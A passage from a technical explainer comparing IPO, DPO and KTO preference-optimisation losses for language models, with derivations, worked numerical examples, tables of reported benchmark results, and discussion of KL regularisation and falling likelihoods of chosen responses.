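Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and everyone prefers the first. The first response beats a response drawn from the reference model with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac34$, counting a comparison with itself as a coin toss. The second wins with probability $\tfrac14$. The difference is one half, so IPO's optimal policy gives the first response a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$. DPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of 1.

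If only 80% of people prefer the first response, the same calculation gives average win probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so IPO's optimum is $\sigma(0.3/\tau)$. For DPO, the reward gap is $\log 4\approx1.39$, so the optimum is $\sigma(1.39/\beta)$.

| $\tau$ or $\beta$ | IPO, 80% prefer it | IPO, all prefer it | DPO, 80% prefer it | DPO, all prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1 |
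| 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | >0.999 | 1 |

If the true preference is 80% but the dataset holds only one rater's vote, for the first response, the policy moves from the "80%" column to the "all" column. At a coefficient of 1, this raises the probability of the first response by five percentage points under IPO and twenty under DPO. At a coefficient of 10, the IPO policy hardly changes, while the DPO policy goes from nearly matching the reference to complete certainty. Even when DPO does not collapse to certainty, IPO stays closer to the reference at the same coefficient, so a $\beta$ that works well for DPO does not indicate a good $\tau$ for IPO.

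### Experiments without a language model

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, in which there is no prompt and the policy chooses from a short list of responses. The first problem had three responses, and each pair was compared once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained a policy of three adjustable numbers for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on A for every value of the coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when regularisation was strong.

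In another test, one response, C, had no wins. DPO drove its probability to zero at every coefficient, while IPO lowered it only gradually as $\tau$ fell. Large datasets contain many responses like this because most appear only once or twice. The dataset listed for this test probably omits a comparison that C lost, since it shows only one win each way between A and B, which would not lead either loss to change C's probability.

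The third test used four responses whose pairwise preferences no single ranking can describe. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and the fourth beats them all. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. The researchers attribute this to the 0.99, which log-odds magnify. That explanation seems inconsistent with the matrix. If every pair appears equally often, the fourth response also has the highest average log-odds (0.82, against 0.60 for the first), and the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks it highest too. The result may instead reflect the particular sample of comparisons or incomplete training.

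A larger, more convincing simulation used 1,000 equally good responses, so the correct policy was uniform, but only 1,000 random comparisons. By chance, a few responses won whenever they appeared and many always lost. With weak regularisation, both methods fitted this noise as if it were a real preference. Stronger regularisation brought IPO close to uniform, but DPO still concentrated probability on the responses that had won by chance. With 100 responses, both methods converged to the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, and IPO needed far fewer.

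The paper's experiments used only bandit policies, and its conclusion leaves language models to future work. The bandit policies could set each response's probability separately and were trained until they converged. A language model shares its parameters across all responses and is usually trained only briefly, so the simulations show what the losses reward but not how much the difference matters in a chatbot.

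### A problem IPO shares with DPO

IPO sets the same target margin for every recorded choice. If several raters compare the same two responses and disagree, their opposing votes offset each other and the average target shrinks. With one vote per pair, the target is $1/(2\tau)$ whether the preference was overwhelming or nearly even.

Hu and colleagues show a drawback of this uniform treatment. Suppose the reference model already answers some prompts exactly as it should and others badly. On the good prompts, the ideal margin is zero, but IPO's target isn't zero and DPO has no finite target. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the data, any loss in a broad family that includes both methods must make the good answers worse if it improves the bad ones. A simulation with one good prompt and one bad prompt gave the same result.

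They also object to how both IPO and DPO behave as regularisation weakens. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, both methods ended up putting all the probability on the first. This is a fault if the model's replies should reflect the range of people's tastes, but not if the goal is the single most popular answer.

### Generating new comparisons during training

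IPO's optimal policy depends on $\mu$, because a response's reward is the probability that it is preferred to a response sampled from $\mu$. Calandriello and colleagues replaced this fixed distribution with the policy being trained. Their method, online IPO, keeps the same loss but samples both responses from the current policy and uses a trained preference model to estimate the probability that one is preferred to the other.

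This turns the problem into a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each tries to write responses that beat the other's while paying a KL penalty for drift. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's minimum is the equilibrium of this game, where

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\tau}.$$

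The policy appears on both sides because it is its own opponent. On average, online IPO updates the policy in the same direction as self-play, in which a policy improves by competing against a copy of itself. Online DPO does not, and with two responses, its solution matches the equilibrium only when people are evenly split between them.

Unlike the original paper, this one trained language models to summarise news articles. The policy had 770 million parameters and the preference model had 3 billion. PaLM 2, a larger language model, picked online IPO's summaries over online DPO's in 60.8% of comparisons, and over those from ordinary reinforcement learning in 79.1%. The preference model supplied probabilities instead of single votes, which should have reduced DPO's problem with unanimous records, but IPO still did better. The two methods scored similarly at low values of $\tau$, and IPO's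 scores fell much faster as $\tau$ rose, as one would expect if $\tau$ restrains IPO more strongly. The experiment covered one task and a small model, and did not test IPO trained on a fixed set of human choices.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the dependence on $\mu$ more closely. Suppose response A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each, and B beats C with probability 0.95. If $\mu$ gives all three equal probability, A's average win probability is 0.53 and B's is 0.63, so IPO favours B even though A beats it head to head. If $\mu$ gives A and B 45% each and C only 10%, A moves narrowly ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling always ranks first a response that beats every other head to head, though for any given set of preferences some way of sampling does. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, sampling doesn't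 change the order of the responses, but it still changes their probabilities. Under some further conditions, sampling the better responses more often makes the policy favour them more strongly.

These effects can build up when developers repeat the process, using each new policy to generate the next dataset. If preferences form a cycle, the policy can circle around the equilibrium without settling. If preferences form a clear ranking, the policy can collapse onto one response, especially when each round's policy also becomes the next reference model. Keeping the original reference model, raising $\tau$ and mixing in older responses help stabilise training. Chen and colleagues found the same patterns in simulations built from human ratings of real responses, and reached similar conclusions for DPO. However, they built the preferences by picking a rating criterion at random for each pair, which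 may have produced some of the 118 cycles they studied.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The margin in IPO's formula sums log-probabilities over the tokens of each response. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) points out that this makes such losses depend on response length, whereas SFT usually averages over tokens. The paper derives a version that averages within the loss and finds a trade-off between response length and scores.

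Whether a program sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens matters for IPO because its target is a fixed number of nats. With two 200-token responses and $\tau=0.1$, summing requires the chosen response to gain 5 nats on the rejected one in total, or 0.025 per token. Averaging requires a gain of 5 nats per token, or 1,000 in total. A developer who averages would have to raise $\tau$ from 0.1 to 20 to bring the total back to 5 nats.

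Software documentation doesn't always make the convention clear. TRL, a widely used training library, offers IPO as an option in its DPO trainer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists a separate version of DPO that divides by the number of tokens, but its entry for IPO doesn't mention length. Anyone who copies a value of $\tau$ from a published experiment therefore needs to check the code for the convention that experiment used.

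## How does KTO learn from one labelled response?

KTO has no second response to cancel the partition function, so it compares a response's log-ratio with a baseline estimated from other examples in the batch. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the form of this comparison on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value monetary gains and losses.

### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

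Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 80% and costs $100 otherwise. On average it earns $60, but Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, note that most people would accept far less than $60 to give it up. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, explained such choices with a value function, which converts an outcome $z$ into how good or bad it seems. Their 1992 version is

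$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<z_0.\end{cases}$$

People judge an outcome by its distance from the reference point $z_0$, which separates gains from losses, rather than by its absolute size. An exponent $\alpha$ below one makes each further dollar matter less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). A coefficient $\lambda$ above one makes a loss hurt more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). In experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$, though individuals varied.

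With those values and a reference point of zero, a gain of $100 is worth about 57.5 and a loss of $100 about −129.5. The gamble is therefore worth $0.8\times57.5-0.2\times129.5\approx20$, the same as a certain gain of about $30.

This calculation uses the probabilities without adjusting them. The full theory adjusts them with a weighting function, because people tend to overestimate the chance of rare outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this function out of KTO on the grounds that nobody sees the full distribution of a language model's responses.

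### From the value function to a loss

In KTO, the outcome is the response's log-ratio, measured in nats instead of dollars. Write $s$ for this log-ratio. The value of a labelled response is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(s-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-s)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$ over the dataset, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights matches the label. Subtracting from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going negative. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, write the loss for one example in an equivalent form that is easier to read:

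$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(s-z_0))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(s-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The difference $s-z_0$ is how far the response's log-ratio exceeds the baseline, in nats. Increasing it lowers the loss on a desirable response and raises the loss on an undesirable one. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how quickly the loss curve flattens on either side of the baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as risk aversion, but in practice it affects drift from the reference model much as DPO's $\beta$ does.

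Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic curve because the exponent made optimisation numerically unstable. With an exponent below one, the slope at the reference point is infinite. Both functions are concave above the reference point and convex below it, but only the logistic levels off. Under the 1992 power function, a gain ten times as large is always worth about 7.6 times as much. Under the logistic curve with $\beta=0.1$, going from 5 to 50 nats above the baseline raises the value's distance from its midpoint about fourfold, and going from 50 to 500 adds almost nothing.

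KTO changes the loss-aversion coefficient more. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to every outcome below the reference point, but KTO sets the weight by label, so a response with a thumbs-up keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its log-ratio is below the baseline. The two schemes agree only if training puts every desirable response above the baseline and every undesirable one below it. The weights for desirable and undesirable responses both default to 1, so KTO has no loss aversion by default.

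For example, with $\beta=0.1$, a baseline of 2 nats and a response with a log-ratio of 5 nats, the curve gives $\sigma(0.1\times(5-2))=\sigma(0.3)\approx0.574$. The loss is $1-0.574=0.426$ if the user gave the response a thumbs-up and 0.574 if they gave it a thumbs-down. The thumbs-down loss is higher because the policy has raised the response's log-ratio above the baseline.

### Estimating the baseline

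Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against all the others the model could have given, so they define the baseline as the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses to the prompt. This average is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

An exact baseline of this kind would remove the partition function. In DPO's derivation, a response's reward is $\beta s+\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy's average reward on the same prompt is $\beta z_0+\beta\log Z(x)$, so subtracting it leaves $\beta(s-z_0)$. In the rice example with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy earns an average reward of about 1.4. The useful reply's reward of 2 is about 0.6 higher, which matches the difference between its log-ratio of 0.70 and the KL divergence of 0.11.

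Measuring the exact baseline would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the microbatch, the small group of examples that a processor handles at once. It pairs the first prompt with the second response, the second prompt with the third response, and so on, until the last prompt gets the first response. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

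$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1.$$

If a microbatch of four examples has mismatched log-ratios of 4, −1, 3 and 2, their average is 2, so the baseline for all four examples is 2. If the log-ratios are 1, −4, −3 and 2, the average is −1, but the baseline is 0 because a KL divergence can't be negative.

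With mismatched pairs, the policy might have to score advice about Git as an answer to a question about freezing rice. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this, and the additional forward pass, because matched responses are often included in the dataset for being very good or very bad. Their log-ratios would be unusually large and give a poor estimate of the average.

The estimate from mismatched pairs is also biased, because the responses don't come from the current policy and don't answer the prompts they are paired with. Clamping the estimate at zero reduces its variance but biases it upwards. Because the whole microbatch shares one estimate, it can't cancel a $Z(x)$ that differs between prompts. The paper defends the estimate on the grounds that people don't see the whole distribution either, and that they give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged.

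Each update treats the estimate $\hat z_0$ as a constant, with no gradient flowing through it, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found more stable. The baseline therefore shifts the curve without directly pulling the policy back towards the reference model, but it still has an indirect effect. If training raises the log-ratios of all responses indiscriminately, the next estimate of $z_0$ also rises, and the desirable responses are no further above it than before.

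The estimate of $z_0$ soon falls to about zero if the reference model has already been through SFT on the same desirable responses. Developers can then fix $z_0$ at zero to save computation. Otherwise they need the estimate, and removing it lowered KTO's scores on maths and reasoning tests.

### Which examples move the policy

With $q=\sigma(\beta(s-z_0))$, the gradient of the loss for one example is

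$$\nabla\ell=\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,q(1-q)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

with a minus sign for a desirable response and a plus sign for an undesirable one. Training therefore raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The factor $q(1-q)$ determines how strongly. The table keeps $\beta=0.1$ and a baseline of 2.

| Log-ratio (nats) | Loss if desirable | Loss if undesirable | $q(1-q)$ |
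|---|---|---|---|
| −98 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00005 |
| −28 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.244 |
| 32 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 102 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |

The push is strongest when a response's log-ratio is at the baseline, and it fades in both directions. At a log-ratio of −98, it is tiny whether the response is desirable or undesirable. That makes sense for an undesirable response, which the policy has already learned to avoid, but a desirable one also gets almost no correction, even though its loss is close to the maximum. In DPO, by contrast, the weight on a pair approaches one as the policy orders the pair more wrongly.

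Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its log-ratio goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ stays bounded. KTO therefore in effect ignores examples that are very hard to fit. This helps if the labels on those examples are wrong and hurts if the policy needs to learn from them. To fix underfitting, they recommend a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor $q(1-q)$ is still 79% of its maximum when the log-ratio is 100 nats from the baseline.

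### How KTO relates to logistic regression

KTO can be read as a binary classifier whose score is $\beta(s-z_0)$. Like logistic regression, it passes the score through $\sigma$ to get a probability, but it uses a different loss. Logistic regression minimises binary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With both weights at 1, KTO's loss is one minus that probability.

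Cross-entropy, like DPO, therefore pushes hardest on the examples the model gets most wrong, while KTO pushes only weakly on them. If $p_c$ is the probability of the correct label, the push is proportional to $1-p_c$ under cross-entropy and to $p_c(1-p_c)$ under KTO. For a desirable response at −28 nats in the table, these factors are 0.953 and 0.045.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, derive the connection for a much simpler model. Their model is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs the probability $p$ that a response is good. They use a fixed probability of 0.5 as the reference. The log-ratio is then $\log 2p$, and with only two possible outcomes the KL divergence has an exact formula. Subtracting one from the other gives

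$$s-z_0=(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Logistic regression uses the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, on their own. KTO multiplies them by $1-p$ and can weight the two labels differently through $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that KTO is a variant of logistic regression in which the extra factor dampens updates whenever the classifier is confident. The formula supports this only when the classifier is confident that a response is good. At $p=0.99$, the factor reduces log-odds of 4.6 to 0.05, but at $p=0.01$ it changes −4.6 only to −4.5.

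The derivation also lets $z_0$ vary with $p$, whereas KTO holds it constant during each update. The formula doesn't carry over to language models, where the number of possible responses is enormous and the baseline is estimated from mismatched pairs. The researchers trained their probes with ordinary cross-entropy, so they offer no experimental evidence about KTO.

A more useful result for language models comes from Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, the paper behind the loss that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3. It connects cross-entropy on single labels to DPO. Let $a$ and $b$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratios of a chosen and a rejected response. Classifying the two separately gives a total loss of

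$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-b)=\log\big(1+e^{-a}+e^{b}+e^{-(a-b)}\big).$$

DPO's loss, $\log(1+e^{-(a-b)})$, is always smaller than the cross-entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy also limits how large DPO's loss can be. Each cross-entropy term involves only one response, so it can be computed from single labels.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the log-ratios are −10 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one, and $\beta=0.1$. DPO's loss is only 0.007, because the chosen response has a much higher log-ratio. The cross-entropy is 1.32, mostly because the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start. Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a shift $\delta$ from both rewards, which they set halfway between the average rewards of the desirable and undesirable responses. In this example, the shift reduces the cross-entropy to 0.16.

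This shift, $\delta$, has the same place in the formula as KTO's baseline, but it can be negative, whereas KTO clamps its baseline at zero or above. A desirable response that has become less likely than in the reference model therefore always counts as a loss under KTO, but may count as a gain when $\delta$ is negative.

### Changing the shape of the curve

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how much the curve matters by training Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic preferences. One variant replaced $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, which makes the curve concave everywhere and turns the loss into cross-entropy with KTO's baseline. Another used a straight line, which they call risk-neutral. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

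| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, concave curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

The concave version lost most of KTO's advantage on maths, reasoning and instruction following, and scored close to DPO on all four tests. Both versions of KTO learned from single labels, so in this experiment the difference between KTO and DPO seems to come mostly from the bounded curve, not from the label format. But standard KTO scored about five points lower on TydiQA than DPO or the concave version.

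Replacing KTO's curved value function with a straight line removes the limit on how far training can push a response. Since no gradient flows through the baseline $z_0$, it also drops out of the update. Training then raises the log-probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones with constant weight. This is essentially the unlikelihood training that produced strings of "when" in the original DPO experiments. The linear version lost nearly all its performance on BBH, though it still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

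These scores come from one model and one dataset, and Jung and colleagues' results suggest that cross-entropy isn't bad in itself. On the Anthropic dialogues, KTO improved their models over SFT by about half as much as DPO did. Plain cross-entropy also trailed DPO, but adding the shift $\delta$ brought it to about DPO's level. The best curve may therefore depend on the baseline and the data.

### Human-aware losses

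Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a class they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the class if it can take the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C.$$

Here $r$ is the log-ratio multiplied by a normalising factor, $v$ is a value function that never decreases, and $Q$ is a distribution over responses that supplies the reference point. The weight $a$ is nonzero, and $C$ is constant for a given dataset. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

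KTO fits this form with $Q$ equal to the policy. To fit DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the rejected response as part of the prompt and make it the only response in $Q$. The reference point is then $\beta$ times the rejected response's log-ratio, and setting $v=\log\sigma$ and $a=-1$ gives exactly DPO's loss. In this form, KTO compares a response with an average rather than with the single alternative DPO uses. IPO doesn't fit the same construction, because its squared error falls and then rises as the margin grows.

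The definition of a human-aware loss doesn't require the value function to be loss-averse, or concave for gains and convex for losses, and DPO's isn't convex anywhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that PPO's clipped objective belongs to the class, but for the proof they construct a $Q$ that puts the reference point at exactly zero. They call these losses "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which developers design around a machine's limitations, and don't claim that the loss understands people. They also think people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

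*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests whether human-aware losses (HALOs) perform better than other methods, using Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion. The two HALOs were DPO and a simplified PPO that used stored responses, with a reward of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. The other two methods were conditional SFT, which trains on good and bad responses marked to tell them apart, and SLiC, which combines a margin loss with ordinary language modelling. GPT-4 judged the results. The HALOs did as well or better at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. The comparison can't isolate the effect of being a HALO, because it includes only two methods of each kind and they differ in many other ways.

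Despite its crude rewards, the simplified PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama. This result suggested that a good-or-bad signal might be enough, and it led Ethayarajh and colleagues to develop KTO.

The KTO paper's tests of loss aversion count against a literal reading of prospect theory. With $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1 on the balanced UltraFeedback data, reducing $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 gave undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the human ratio of 2.25. The BBH score dropped from 52.6 to 30.5 and the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 47.0. Doubling the original $\lambda_D$ instead also lowered both scores, to 45.3 and 43.0.

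A 2025 paper explains KTO without any psychology. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, relate its loss to the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $T=\sigma(\beta(s-z_0))-\tfrac12$, which always lies between −½ and ½. With both weights at 1, the average loss on desirable examples plus the average loss on undesirable ones is

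$$1-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{desirable}}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}[T]\big).$$

The largest value of the bracket, over all functions $T$ within those limits, is the total variation distance between the desirable and undesirable examples. Minimising KTO's loss therefore means finding the function that best separates them. By the same argument, the cross-entropy version is related to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A real policy may not reach the theoretical minimum, because its probabilities must sum to one, so it can't raise the log-ratios of all desirable responses without limit if such responses are common. Even so, a bounded curve makes a sensible training loss because minimising it favours separating the two kinds of example, whether or not the curve resembles human judgement.

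*Humanline*, by Liu and two of KTO's creators, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, extends KTO's psychological account by adding the probability weighting that KTO left out. They argue that online training works well partly because its samples are closer to what people think the policy is likely to produce, and that clipping in PPO and GRPO imitates a human distortion of probability. Their versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clip each token's log-ratio.

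On instruction following with Llama3-8B-Instruct, online training had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training, and the modified losses closed this gap using the same offline data. This works only if the reference model already gives the data a high enough likelihood. The researchers assumed that people's distortion of probabilities has the same shape for text as for money, but didn't measure how people perceive a model's probabilities. Their results are therefore better evidence for the two modifications than for the psychological explanation.

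### Choosing the weights and the learning rate

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are most useful when one label is much more common than the other. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32.$$

If a chatbot has collected 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, a developer can set $\lambda_U=1$ and choose $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. If the counts are reversed, the developer can set $\lambda_D=1$ and choose $\lambda_U$ between about 6.7 and 10. These ranges are empirical. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three datasets of human preferences, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. The researchers suspect that desirable examples deserve slightly more weight because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For a task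 such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest that giving undesirable examples more weight may work better.

KTO is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. The best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, because KTO subtracts a baseline from the log-ratios, which tends to make them smaller. For models with about 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at $5\times10^{-6}$, compared with DPO's default of $5\times10^{-7}$. If the rate is too high, the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable responses both fall, when only those of the undesirable ones should. Most of the paper's experiments used DPO's default rate for every method to keep the comparison even, which may have lowered KTO's performance.

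The paper recommends a $\beta$ of 0.1 in most cases, 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 if the reference model is already very good. The best settings for DPO, including $\beta$, may not be the best for KTO. Each microbatch needs at least two examples, since a single example has no other response to pair with its prompt.

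## What does KL regularisation do in each method?

RLHF penalises drift from the reference model by sampling the policy's own responses and averaging their log-ratios. DPO, IPO and KTO instead compute log-ratios only for prompts and responses already in the dataset, so a response outside it can gain a great deal of probability without directly changing the loss. The reference model still affects training, though differently in each method.

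| Method | Responses behind the log-ratios | Role of the coefficient | Role of the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Written by the policy during training | Price of each nat of drift | Penalty in the objective |
| DPO | Stored pairs | $\beta$ scales the margin | Only in the derivation |
| IPO | Stored pairs | $\tau$ sets the target margin, $1/(2\tau)$ | Only in the derivation |
| KTO | Stored single responses | $\beta$ sets how soon the value curve flattens | A rough estimate serves as the baseline $z_0$ |

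DPO and IPO produce the same policy as training with an explicit KL penalty if the data cover every possible response, the policy can represent any distribution, and training reaches a finite optimum. Language-model training meets none of these conditions. KTO has no derivation of this equivalence because its KL term is a reference point rather than a penalty.

### Moving both responses together

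Multiplying the policy's probabilities for both responses by the same number leaves DPO's loss unchanged, and IPO likewise controls only the ratio between the two, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 nats and the rejected one −3, a margin of 5. Subtracting 10 nats from both gives −8 and −13. The margin is still 5, but the policy is now about 3,000 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response.

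Every coefficient in the table is 0.1, and KTO's baseline is zero. The table's KTO loss is the sum of the loss on the chosen response, labelled desirable, and the loss on the rejected one, labelled undesirable.

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | IPO loss | KTO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −3 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.876 |
| −8, −13 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.904 |
| −98, −103 | 0.474 | 0 | 1.000 |

KTO's summed loss rises because it depends on where each response lies relative to the baseline. For a margin of 5, the loss is lowest when one log-ratio is 2.5 nats above the baseline and the other is 2.5 nats below it. But the correction is weak, since raising both log-ratios by one nat lowers the loss by only about 0.005 at −8 and −13, and by almost nothing at −98 and −103.

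This correction also depends on the clamp that keeps the baseline from going below zero. Without it, a drop of 10 nats across all responses would lower the baseline by 10 too, and KTO's loss would stay the same.

A common shift matters because the probability lost by the two labelled replies goes to other replies, and the KL divergence depends on which ones. Suppose the reference model gives the useful rice reply a probability of 0.10, the vague one 0.50, and all other replies 0.40 in total. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the policy gives the useful reply 0.74, the vague one 0.02 and the rest 0.24. If the other replies keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is 1.3 nats. After the shift, the two labelled replies together have a probability below 0.0001. If the other replies share the rest in their original proportions, the KL divergence is 0.9 nats. If it all goes to one reply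 that the reference model would write once in a million attempts, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. All three policies have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss.

### Why chosen responses lose probability

This kind of shift happens in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both fall sharply after DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves but the chosen responses become less likely.

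The effect appeared in a very small experiment in which the model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT, the researchers ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. These figures are averages over ten prompts. IPO gave similar results.

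Razin and colleagues trace this to how a network scores tokens, which is by taking the dot product of a vector for the prompt with a vector for each token. A training step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, for illustration, that each token's vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for mildness, and that "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 1). Adding this to the prompt's vector changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the score of "Yes" also rises because "Never" is the more negative of the two answers.

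The same thing can happen with whole responses when the chosen and rejected ones have similar internal representations. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations largely prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

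A drop in the chosen response's probability isn't always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

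This can't be positive, so moving away from the reference model tends to lower it. In the experiments, win rates first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, then got worse. Some of the probability may go to better responses that aren't in the dataset, but how much depends on how the network generalises.

It is unclear how far these results apply to KTO, because Razin and colleagues' main analysis covers losses that depend only on the difference between two log-probabilities, which excludes KTO. KTO raises the probability of a desirable response again when the response falls below the baseline, though only weakly once it has fallen far. But Ethayarajh and colleagues found that desirable responses lose probability under KTO when the learning rate is too high.

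### Responses the data don't cover

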